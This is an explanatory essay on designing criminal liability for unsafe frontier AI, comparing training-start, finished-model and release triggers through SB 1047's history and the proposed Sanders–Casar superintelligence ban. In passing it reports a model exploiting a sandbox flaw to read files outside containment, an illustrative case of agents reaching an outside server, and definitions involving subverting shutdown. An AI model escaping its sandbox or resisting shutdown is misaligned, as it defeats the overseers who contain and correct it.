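# Training or release: when a criminal offence over unsafe frontier AI should attach

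## How a frontier model is made and what a crime consists of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. They write text and software, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities could also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's network, and researchers also worry about models that act against their developers' wishes. If a legislature decides to make it a crime to develop a dangerously unsafe model, it must also decide at what point the developer commits the offence.

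The *trigger* of an offence is the event that completes the prohibited act, so that prosecutors can charge someone from then on. The main candidates are the start of training, the point at which a finished model exists, and the release of that model to people outside the company. An early trigger lets the state step in before anyone gets hurt, but it also covers developers whose models would have hurt no one. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, lists seven design factors. The first is the choice between preventing harm and responding to it, and another is that interventions further upstream are blunter.

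### The life of a model

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers commit much of that money, and the computing power ("compute") it buys, in advance. For this reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU's AI Act, tell developers to estimate their total training compute before the main run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Act itself is binding law, and the Commission enforces these duties with fines, not prosecutions. A developer therefore knows roughly how big a frontier model will be before training begins,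 but not what it will be able to do.

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A *training run* is the computation that does this, from the first update of the weights to the last. The main run, or pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Commercial developers publish little about their runs, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at a university in Abu Dhabi, gives the full record of the team's own. The team's largest model, with about 375 billion weights, is not among the most capable in the world, but it went through the usual stages.

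The team began with small experimental runs to fix settings such as the mix of data, because the main run would use most of the compute. The main run had two phases, of 210,000 and 240,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights), and the team changed the data mix between them. The model processed about 15.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Four further stages added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and taught the model to handle much longer documents.

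Roughly every 250 steps the team saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights at that point, which people can run and test much like a finished model. The main run produced about 1,800 checkpoints, but to save storage the team deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. Checkpoints matter to a criminal court because a working model exists long before training ends, and because investigators can test the copy from a given date, if the company still has it, as evidence of what the developer could have discovered by then.

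*Post-training* is further training and adjustment after the main run, and it can change what a model can do and what it will do. The K2 Team spent 13.3 days on it. The team trained five separate versions of the model, each rewarded for success in a different field such as search or scientific reasoning, then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took minutes. A last round of training on worked demonstrations filled the gaps that testing had exposed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger main runs. A model that looks harmless when the main run ends may therefore become harmful later.

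Testing goes on throughout, and *internal use*, the developer's own use of a model for real work, often starts well before outsiders get access. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), its report on testing the model, early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use, because it was worried that the model might damage internal systems. Internal use of an early version began on 24 February 2026. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive work.

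*Release* means giving people outside the developer access to a model, either through a service or by publishing the weights. Statutes often use the word "deploy" for this. A company can switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that strangers have already copied, and this difference matters to any criminal law.

### The disputed edges of "training" and "release"

A statute that makes it a crime to "train" an unsafe model must define when training begins. There is no obvious starting point, because the small experiments that precede the main run are also training. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the "large pre-training run", which builds general capabilities, and as including everything the same developer later does to the model. Its officials concede that techniques such as merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.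 When they count compute, they include the generation of private synthetic data for training, even samples the developer discards, but exclude failed experiments and safety tests.

A run is also not always one continuous computation. When the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, engineers may return to an earlier checkpoint and resume from there. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on its previous model, describes the "clean" run as a reconstruction that joins the checkpoints leading to the final model and omits the abandoned branches. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether those branches belong to the run named in the indictment, and whether a restart begins a new one. The end of a run is equally unclear, because developers continue to fine-tune their models after release.

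"Release" is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card describes a decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", yet a footnote states that "the model has not been released". An engineer can make sense of both statements, but a jury would need to know which meaning of "release" the legislature intended. Later in the year, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described two products with identical weights, one for the general public and one with looser safeguards for vetted users. A statute that forbids releasing "a model" with a dangerous ability would therefore need to specify whether "model" means the weights alone or the weights together with their safeguards. Outside testers also had access to that model before its launch. Drafters would presumably exempt such testing, since otherwise a developer would commit the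 offence by inviting scrutiny.

Internal use falls between training and release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A few definitions expressly include internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if it performs tasks that shape the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, even when outsiders can use it too. The European Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example where the model runs processes essential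 to a service for third parties.

The choice of definition matters in practice because outsiders can see a public launch but usually cannot see internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments generally lack basic visibility into it. A prosecutor would depend heavily on the company's own records or on a whistleblower to prove when internal use began.

### What a prosecutor must prove

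In common-law countries such as the United States and England, a crime has several elements, and the prosecutor must prove each beyond reasonable doubt. The *prohibited act* (*actus reus*) is the conduct, such as hitting, selling, or sometimes failing to do what the law requires. The *fault element* (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that must go with it. Many offences add a circumstance or a result. Handling stolen goods, for instance, consists of receiving goods (the act) that are stolen (the circumstance) while knowing that they are stolen (the fault). Murder requires that the defendant caused a death (the result).

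Criminal law recognises several grades of fault. A person who intends a result aims at it. Someone who acts with knowledge is aware of the relevant fact, or practically certain of the result. Recklessness is seeing a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Negligence is missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, though criminal courts usually require a gross lapse. Few AI developers intend a catastrophe, so recklessness is a more realistic basis than intent for an offence of this kind. But it is hard to prove, because the prosecutor must show what particular people actually believed, using their messages, test results and meeting minutes. American courts can convict a company for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. A company cannot be imprisoned, though, and the case against a manager must rest on that manager's own conduct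 and state of mind.

Act and fault must also coincide in time. When an act continues, courts can find that this requirement is met even if the fault arose after the act began. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner*, an English case of the late 1960s, a driver stopped his car on a constable's foot, perhaps by accident, and then delayed moving it. The court upheld his conviction for assault because the act was still going on when he formed the guilty state of mind. A training run that lasts for months raises the same issue, which a drafter can settle by choosing whether to criminalise *starting* a run or *carrying one on*.

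Legislatures sometimes relax the ordinary pattern. Under *strict liability* the prosecutor need not prove fault for at least one part of the offence, so in most places a driver with a faulty speedometer is still guilty of speeding. A *preparatory offence*, such as carrying a crowbar with intent to break into a house, is complete before any harm occurs. An *endangerment offence*, such as drunk driving, consists of creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. These categories overlap, and drunk driving usually also involves strict liability because the driver need not know that he or she is over the limit. A crime of unsafe training could be a preparatory offence if the legislature regards training as a step towards a harmful release, or an endangerment offence if it regards training as dangerous in itself.

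### Civil penalties

Nearly all existing law on frontier models is civil. A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer must pay to the state. The government usually has to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred, and a defendant who loses receives neither a prison sentence nor a criminal record. Because less is at stake, legislatures attach civil penalties to breaches of paperwork and procedural duties that they would hesitate to punish with prison.

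*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI laws up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shows how these duties have converged. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and reduce them. Nearly all the texts also require security for the model weights. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are statutes of this type, and both rely on civil penalties. California's earlier S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also relied on civil penalties, and its duties began before training. S.B. 53 covers internal use as well. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use and send the state quarterly summaries. A company that breaks such a *safeguard duty*, a legal duty to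 have a stated protection in place, owes a civil penalty, but no one there commits a crime by breaking it.

### The example run

The following timeline is invented. It gives the competing triggers a common set of facts.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The main training run starts. The company's own safety protocol requires a certain level of security for the weights, and the company does not have it in place. |
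| 60 | A checkpoint does unexpectedly well on a test of hacking ability. |
| 100 | The main run ends, and post-training follows. |
| 130 | Staff begin to use the model for real work inside the company. |
| 140 | During a test, agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) reach a server belonging to an outside company. |
| 180 | The company releases the model to the public. |

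All of this is plausible. Anthropic, too, saw signs of unusual capability in Mythos Preview during training, and its staff used the model for weeks before any partner had it. The September 2026 system card describes a milder version of what happens on Day 140. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

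Whether the managers committed an offence depends heavily on what they believed, which the timeline does not specify. An investigator could prove on day 0 that security was missing by comparing the protocol with the computers, but the weights are then still close to random numbers and a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. By day 60 the weights are worth stealing, and the same gap exposes them. The hacking result, by contrast, changes what people know. A manager who approved the start of the run without suspecting the model's hacking ability was not reckless about that ability on day 0, and the later test does not change that. If the offence is carrying on an unsafe run, a manager who reads the result on day 60 and lets the computation continue is in much the same position as the driver in *Fagan*.

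## Liability from the start of training: SB 1047

The start of training is the earliest of the candidate triggers. At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have put duties on developers before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's penalties were civil, but earlier drafts also exposed developers to prosecution for perjury and prohibited them from starting training if the risk was too great.

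### The first update of the weights

A criminal court needs to know the exact moment when liability begins. The most workable choice is the first update of the weights in a run that the developer plans to take past the legal size threshold. The training log records the update, and the developer's budget shows the planned size. Buying chips or collecting data would be a poor choice, since a company can do both and never train anything.

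SB 1047 was less precise about when training begins. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, made its first duties due "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The bill defined fifteen terms, but not "train" or "begin". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million based on cloud prices when training started. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, while the dollar figure would have stayed in the statute.

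Small trial runs do not count as the start of training under either wording, because each produces a separate model far below the threshold and the engineers discard its weights. If they keep the weights and continue training them, the trial was the start of the main run, even if the company called it an experiment.

A restart from a checkpoint is not a new start either, because the weights carry over, whereas a restart from fresh random numbers is. The word "initially" in SB 1047 supports this reading, since a model has only one initial training. Suppose that on day 70 of the example run the prediction error jumps and the engineers go back to the checkpoint from day 50. A manager who has read the hacking result from day 60 tells them to resume. A crime of *starting* an unsafe run would not cover this deliberate and fully informed decision, because the run began on day 0. Only a ban on continuing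 an unsafe run would cover it.

Continued training of an old model raises a different problem, because the first update may have happened years earlier. SB 1047 treated sufficiently large fine-tuning (further training on new data) as a new start. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute was creating a new covered model, and had to meet the bill's duties before beginning. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024 had instead set the threshold at 25% of the compute used to train the original model.

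Both rules measure size, which is a weak guide to how much a model changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, compares leaked figures for GPT-4 with OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning. GPT-4's original training apparently used about 13 trillion tokens, whereas fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million. A developer could therefore make an old model much more dangerous without coming close to what either rule would count as a second start of training.

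The hardest case is a run that crosses the threshold only because the company extends it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then adds another 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds 10^26, but the fine-tuning rule does not apply because the model was not a covered model when the extra training began. If a court went by the final total, the company broke its duties at the start, when it was planning a smaller run and had no reason to think it owed any. If the court went by the original plan, the company never owed those duties, because they fall due before training begins and that point had passed. Neither reading suits a criminal statute, but a drafter could solve the problem by adding a second trigger that requires the safeguards before the update that takes the run over the threshold.

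In ordinary cases a court would have to rely on the developer's plan. Little computation has been done on day 1, so a state that wants to act then must prove the size of the intended run from budgets and chip reservations. A company that plans a covered run and abandons it after a month has therefore still broken the rule. The first draft of SB 1047 relied even more on prediction. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to match the benchmark scores of a 10^26-operation model, so a developer had to forecast its model's scores to find out whether the law applied. The June draft dropped this test and added the $100 million condition.

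### What the enrolled bill required, and when

Section 22603(a) listed the developer's duties before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, with security "appropriate in light of the risks". It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training run and every copy under its control. It had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, and publish a redacted copy. It also had to take reasonable care over any other measures needed to keep its models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for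 a person.

A developer could meet all of these preparatory requirements without knowing what the model would be able to do, because the protocol only had to describe how the developer would test for danger, and the testing came later.

Subsections (b) and (c) applied later, when the developer first used the model for anything beyond its training, its "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, or released it, if that came sooner. Before then, subsection (b) required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Subsection (c), the bill's only outright ban, prohibited such use or release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

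In the example run, these rules apply from day 130, when internal use begins, rather than from the public release fifty days later. The exemption covered only training and evaluation "of the covered model", so it would not have covered a company's use of the model to write software for its successor. It would have covered the tests on days 60 and 140, as long as a court considered them reasonable.

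However, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty under section 22606 only once a violation had caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For the smallest covered model, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million, a fiftieth of the damage that counted as critical harm, although the attorney general could also claim damages. The formula would also have produced almost no penalty on day 0, when little compute had been used, unless a court counted the whole planned run.

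The attorney general could still have sought an injunction on day 1 requiring the company to install the missing security, without showing that anyone had come to harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, is therefore wrong to say that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. It is also wrong about the penalty, which any bodily injury or property damage could trigger.

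The power to seek an injunction might have achieved little early in a training run, though. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The attorney general could hardly show that on day 0, when the weights are still worthless to a thief. By day 60 the attorney general would have a real argument, but might not know it. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which included events such as stolen weights, failed controls and a model acting on its own, but not an alarming test score. The attorney general would probably have learned of such a score only from an employee, and the bill protected whistleblowers for that purpose.

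### From forecasting danger to taking care

The legislature reached this arrangement gradually. California Legislature records list ten amended versions of the bill between 20 March and 22 August 2024, and over those months the drafters moved away from asking developers to judge a model before training it.

The bill began in February as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modification. A hazardous capability was, roughly, one that would make critical harm significantly easier to cause. The draft allowed a developer to make this determination if its model would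 score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that plainly lacked such capabilities or had already received a positive determination. This could help a company that was catching up, but a company building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to compare it with.

A developer that made the determination was exempt from the other duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. Other developers had to put the safeguards in place and "refrain from initiating training" if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. This duty was the closest that any version of the bill came to a rule against training a dangerous model. It was a civil duty, and a first violation carried a penalty of up to 10% of development costs, excluding labour. Under the February draft, the penalty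 required no harm, but injunctions were available only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat; the final bill reversed these conditions.

In April the drafters relaxed the forecasting requirement. The California Legislature's version of 8 April protected a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination, if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. In the example run, a company that had wrongly certified the model as harmless would learn of its mistake on day 60 but have until day 130 to report it, or longer if post-training counted as training. On 16 April the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was by then called, made the determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". The June draft then replaced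 "reasonably exclude" with "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty.

The California Chamber of Commerce still objected after these changes. It complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train the model until it knew. This was a misreading, because the June draft let developers that could not claim the exemption train under the ordinary duties. An objection to the duty to refrain from risky training would have been stronger, since that duty applied to exactly those developers and required them to judge a model before it was trained.

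The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless accepted the chamber's underlying point. Its analysis called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists", and said it made little sense to exempt some very large models completely if all of them are inherently risky. The committee removed the exemption.

The committee also looked at the word "refrain", which appeared in the rules on both training and release. Citing a dictionary, it argued that a duty to refrain might only oblige a developer to try its best. It therefore rewrote the release rule as a flat prohibition. It replaced the parallel rule on training with a general duty to implement reasonable measures against unreasonable risk. Part of the old idea survives in the enrolled text, which mentions a duty to take reasonable care to avoid *producing* a model that poses an unreasonable risk.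 A civil court might have held that a particular training run was so reckless that reasonable care meant not starting it, but the final bill did not state this explicitly.

The August amendments went further in the same direction, replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. They also moved the duty to specify particular tests from before training to before deployment. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative and developers might not be able to name the tests in advance.

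Although the drafters gave up on judging a model before training, they required developers to judge the finished model earlier. The ban on using a dangerous model applied to "commercial, public, or widespread" use in February and to commercial or public use in June. The enrolled bill extended the ban to any use beyond training and evaluation, including work inside the company.

| Version (2024) | Before training, the developer had to | Certification under penalty of perjury | Civil penalty without harm or imminent threat? |
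|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Decide whether it could exclude hazardous capabilities; if not, put safeguards in place and not start if an unreasonable risk remained | Before training, if it claimed to exclude them | Yes |
| 5 June | Do the same, but with an optional exemption | Before training if it claimed the exemption, again after testing, and yearly | Yes, from 2026 |
| 18 June (committee amendments) | Put safeguards, a protocol and reasonable measures in place | Within 30 days of release, and yearly while the model was in use | Yes |
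| Enrolled | Put safeguards and a protocol in place and take reasonable care | None | No |

### Perjury before training

Perjury was the only crime in any version of SB 1047, and for about four months the bill's text would have allowed a person to commit it before training began. Opponents emphasized this, and the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Brookings replied that perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, and quoted Wiener's answer to the critics that "good faith mistakes are not perjury."

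Wiener was right about the law. Suppose that the chief technology officer in the example run had certified, before day 0, that the model would have no hazardous capability. If the officer honestly believed this, the surprise on day 60 would not make the certification a crime. If the officer had an internal forecast of strong hacking ability and certified the opposite, the crime would be lying to the state, not training the model. It would be complete when the officer signed, and a prosecutor could prove it even if the model later turned out to be harmless.

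The committee's June amendments limited the perjury provision to certificates due after release, and the August amendments removed it. Calvin said the resulting bill imposed no new criminal liability. Developers who lied in their statements would have faced the civil liability that California already applies to false documents. Brookings doubted that the change mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and intent is hard to prove, but it noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might have abused the provision.

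### Anthropic's objection and the veto

Another change in August mattered more, and Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, had asked for it. In July the company wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. Its first request was a shift from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to "a deterrence model". On this view, the state should make developers pay if their models cause a catastrophe and let them work out how to avoid one. It should not decide in advance which precautions are adequate, because the industry is still working out what good practice is.

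The sponsors conceded on the penalty but kept the duties. Calvin said the new harm condition addressed concerns about premature enforcement while still protecting the public. Brookings judged that it significantly reduced the bill's protective power, because the attorney general could previously have sued over negligent practices before any harm occurred. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) was still concerned that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the whole bill before any harm, a power it called much narrower than the earlier one but "still a vector for overreach".

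Anthropic had a point about prescriptive standards, because a regulator who sets the details of a security standard before anyone has trained the model may well get them wrong. But the enrolled bill let each developer write its own protocol, so the objection has less force against a penalty for ignoring that protocol. Deterrence has a weakness too, since it works only if the eventual penalty is large enough and comes soon enough to matter. The committee had quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that regulation will almost certainly come too late if it waits for frontier systems to cause concrete harm.

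Newsom vetoed the bill for different reasons. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, describes the bill as requiring safeguards and policies to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the governor objected that it ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Newsom wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he also objected that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

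Both points would count against almost any law that takes effect at the start of training, although neither is an objection to early duties as such. At that stage nobody knows whether customers will use a general-purpose model to run a power station or to write birthday cards, so legislators cannot sort models by use. The planned size of the training run is one of the few facts available, and a legislature that wants to act then will probably have to rely on it, despite the errors this brings. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it as an improvement on the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

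### What a prosecutor could charge on day 0

Suppose a legislature made it a crime to begin training without meeting the duties in section 22603(a). In the example run, the company starts on day 0 without the security its own protocol requires. The prosecutor would have to prove that the run began, that the company planned it to exceed the threshold, that the security was missing, and that the accused manager knew this or consciously took the risk. The log, the budget, an inspection of the computers and the manager's messages could establish all four. SB 1047 would have made the prosecutor's task easier by requiring a protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and by requiring the developer to put named senior people in charge.

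The company would be charged with lacking a safeguard, and none of this evidence concerns what its model can do. The charge would be the same if the model turned out to be useless. This limits the sentence a court could fairly impose, and a conviction would not show whether the model was dangerous.

The wording would also need to change for a criminal offence. Security "appropriate in light of the risks" is a reasonable civil standard, but it makes liability depend on a forecast again. A defendant could argue that nearly random weights carry no risk, and that the company meant to finish the security work before the weights became valuable. The duty to implement the protocol "as written" avoids that argument and is the better basis for a charge, but it gives companies a reason to promise little. SB 1047 countered this by requiring the protocol itself to reflect reasonable care, and by letting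 a court compare it with other developers' protocols. In a criminal trial, a protocol slightly worse than a competitor's would be weak grounds for conviction.

Prosecutors would find it much harder to use a criminal version of the duty the committee deleted, which barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. They would have to show that the risk was already unreasonable on day 0 and that a particular manager saw it, and in the example run the hacking result came as a surprise. How well developers can forecast such abilities is an empirical question, but the February draft shows how easily a legislature can let hindsight into the test. Under that draft, a risk counted as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several expert bodies, had identified it by the time of *release*, so a rival's warning on day 170 could have made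 a determination from before day 0 unreasonable. This gives developers a reason to keep checking in a civil scheme, but in a criminal one it would convict people for failing to know something that nobody had yet discovered.

The drafter must also decide how the offence applies once training has begun. The February draft required safeguards before training "and until" the developer could make a positive safety determination, so a security gap was a new breach every day. The enrolled text kept only "before". If a criminal statute copied that wording, the offence would be complete at the first training update, and a company that noticed the gap ten days later could not undo its crime by closing it. Making it an offence to start *or continue* training without the safeguards would give managers a reason to fix the gap or stop the run before there was a valuable model to steal.

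## Liability for a finished model: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A legislature that wants to punish people for making a dangerous model, and not just for lacking safeguards, should attach the offence when such a model exists rather than when training starts. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, comes closest to this approach. The bill is still a proposal. Its criminal penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

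### When a model is finished

Strictly speaking, training ends with the last update of the weights. The training log records that update, but nobody can know it was the last until the developer has permanently stopped training the model. If a company releases a model in spring and trains it further in autumn, the end of training moves by six months. A court therefore could not use this rule to date a crime while the model is still in use.

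The end of the main training run is a better candidate because engineers plan it in advance, but it is not always a single date. The K2 Team ran four more stages between its main run and post-training, so a lawyer could argue that the run ended either before or after them. If the team had stopped after merging its five versions of the model, the finished model would have been created after the last training update, by simple arithmetic on saved weights.

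A deeper problem is that a model can be dangerous before training ends, because the checkpoint from the day before is almost the same model and already works. A model can also gain abilities later with no change to its weights, for example when engineers connect it to new software or set many copies to work together. The Sanders–Casar bill covers AI "systems", which could include the surrounding software. If it does, someone could commit the offence years after training by connecting an old model to new software.

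### Three ways to draft the offence

A drafter could make it a crime to *complete the main run* of a model that has a forbidden property. The log would show the completion date, which is day 100 in the example run. But a company with a dangerous checkpoint on day 60 could use it, or have it stolen, during the next forty days without committing the offence. The company could also postpone the offence indefinitely by scheduling a longer run and never finishing it. And if the property first appeared during post-training, completing the main run would not have been an offence.

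Making the crime complete at the *first checkpoint with the forbidden property* follows the danger more closely, since anyone who has a checkpoint can run it. Investigators could often date the crime well. The K2 Team usually kept a checkpoint about every 1% of the main run, which is roughly one a day in a hundred-day run. However, investigators who test an old checkpoint a year later with better methods may discover an ability that nobody could have found when it was saved, so liability should depend on what the tests available at the time would have shown. The developer may also commit the prohibited act overnight, when the computers save a file nobody has examined, and convicting people for that would punish an accident. If the statute requires knowledge instead, nobody is guilty until someone discovers the property.

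The drafter could therefore make it a crime to keep a model after learning what it can do. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, already treats possession as an act if the person knew of their control over the thing for long enough to have been able to give it up. This would give a developer a short time to comply. The act and the fault would also coincide, because the developer would be keeping the model while knowing what it can do. The offence would cover a model in training, a model finished years ago, and a copy held by a thief who has never trained anything.

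The statute would have to say how a developer can lawfully stop possessing a model. Deleting the weights would end the possession, but it would also destroy the best evidence of when the model acquired the property and whether managers knew earlier. A safer rule would require the developer to stop training and using the model, lock up the weights, tell the authorities and wait for instructions.

The main weakness of a possession offence is that a company can avoid guilty knowledge by not testing. Courts generally treat deliberate blindness as knowledge only if the person already believed the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it, so ordinary neglect is not enough. In a large company, a junior tester may also know something that no manager does. A possession offence would therefore work only alongside a duty to test at fixed intervals and report the results to a named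 manager.

### What the bill would do

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, proposes that no one may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. The summary does not mention possession, although a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency is running and has set rules.

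The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the threshold at which developers must notify the European Commission. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

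The sponsors compare the maximum prison sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani's critical blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) explains as dissolution by a court. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

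Sanders mainly argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand their technology and are losing control of it, so society should not let them make it more powerful. Casar objects to voluntary commitments that rest on each company's tolerance for risk, and told reporters that no other industry works this way. Fortune also quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who both support the bill.

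The sponsors also say they are holding the companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders dated 3 September, quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. These promises support the temporary pause better than the permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only if safeguards were inadequate, and the ban would apply to superintelligence however good the safeguards were.

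### The disputed definition

The sponsors described superintelligence in several ways, and the differences would change the date of the crime.

| Version | Comparison with humans | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so | Or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government |
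| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Or can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Sanders on X, 3 September | "Smarter than any human" | And can operate beyond human control |
| Introduced bill, 23 September, as Stan reports it | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

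The source for Sanders's post on X is Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Fortune and Roll Call also report that the introduced bill covers only systems that exceed human cognition, so the sponsors seem to have dropped the word "match" between the announcement and the introduction.

This change is substantial because a model that improves steadily will match people before it exceeds them, perhaps months earlier in the same training run. Roll Call explains that a system that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that superintelligence is something beyond it. Congress has not used these terms consistently. According to BillTrack50's summary, a Senate bill from July 2025 uses "match or exceed human intelligence" to define AGI, while Legisletter's *S. 2938*, on another bill from that year, links almost the same phrase to superintelligence.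 On the day Sanders announced his ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to be AGI. Under the wording in the summary of the ban, a prosecutor could have used Brockman's remark as evidence that OpenAI had already built a forbidden system.

The phrase "can easily be modified" would bring the date forward again. Post-training takes days or weeks, so a model that needs only post-training to pass the test might already count as superintelligence when the main run ends. A company could not then avoid the law by skipping post-training. But the summary does not define "easily", and a modification that is easy for a frontier developer may be impossible for anyone else.

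Even the stricter wording leaves a jury much to decide. It does not specify whether the comparison is with an average adult, an expert in each field or the best person alive, and the verdict could depend on how someone divides human thought into "domains or tasks" before counting them. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The department could resolve much of this vagueness by publishing tests with pass marks, but not until it had been set up.

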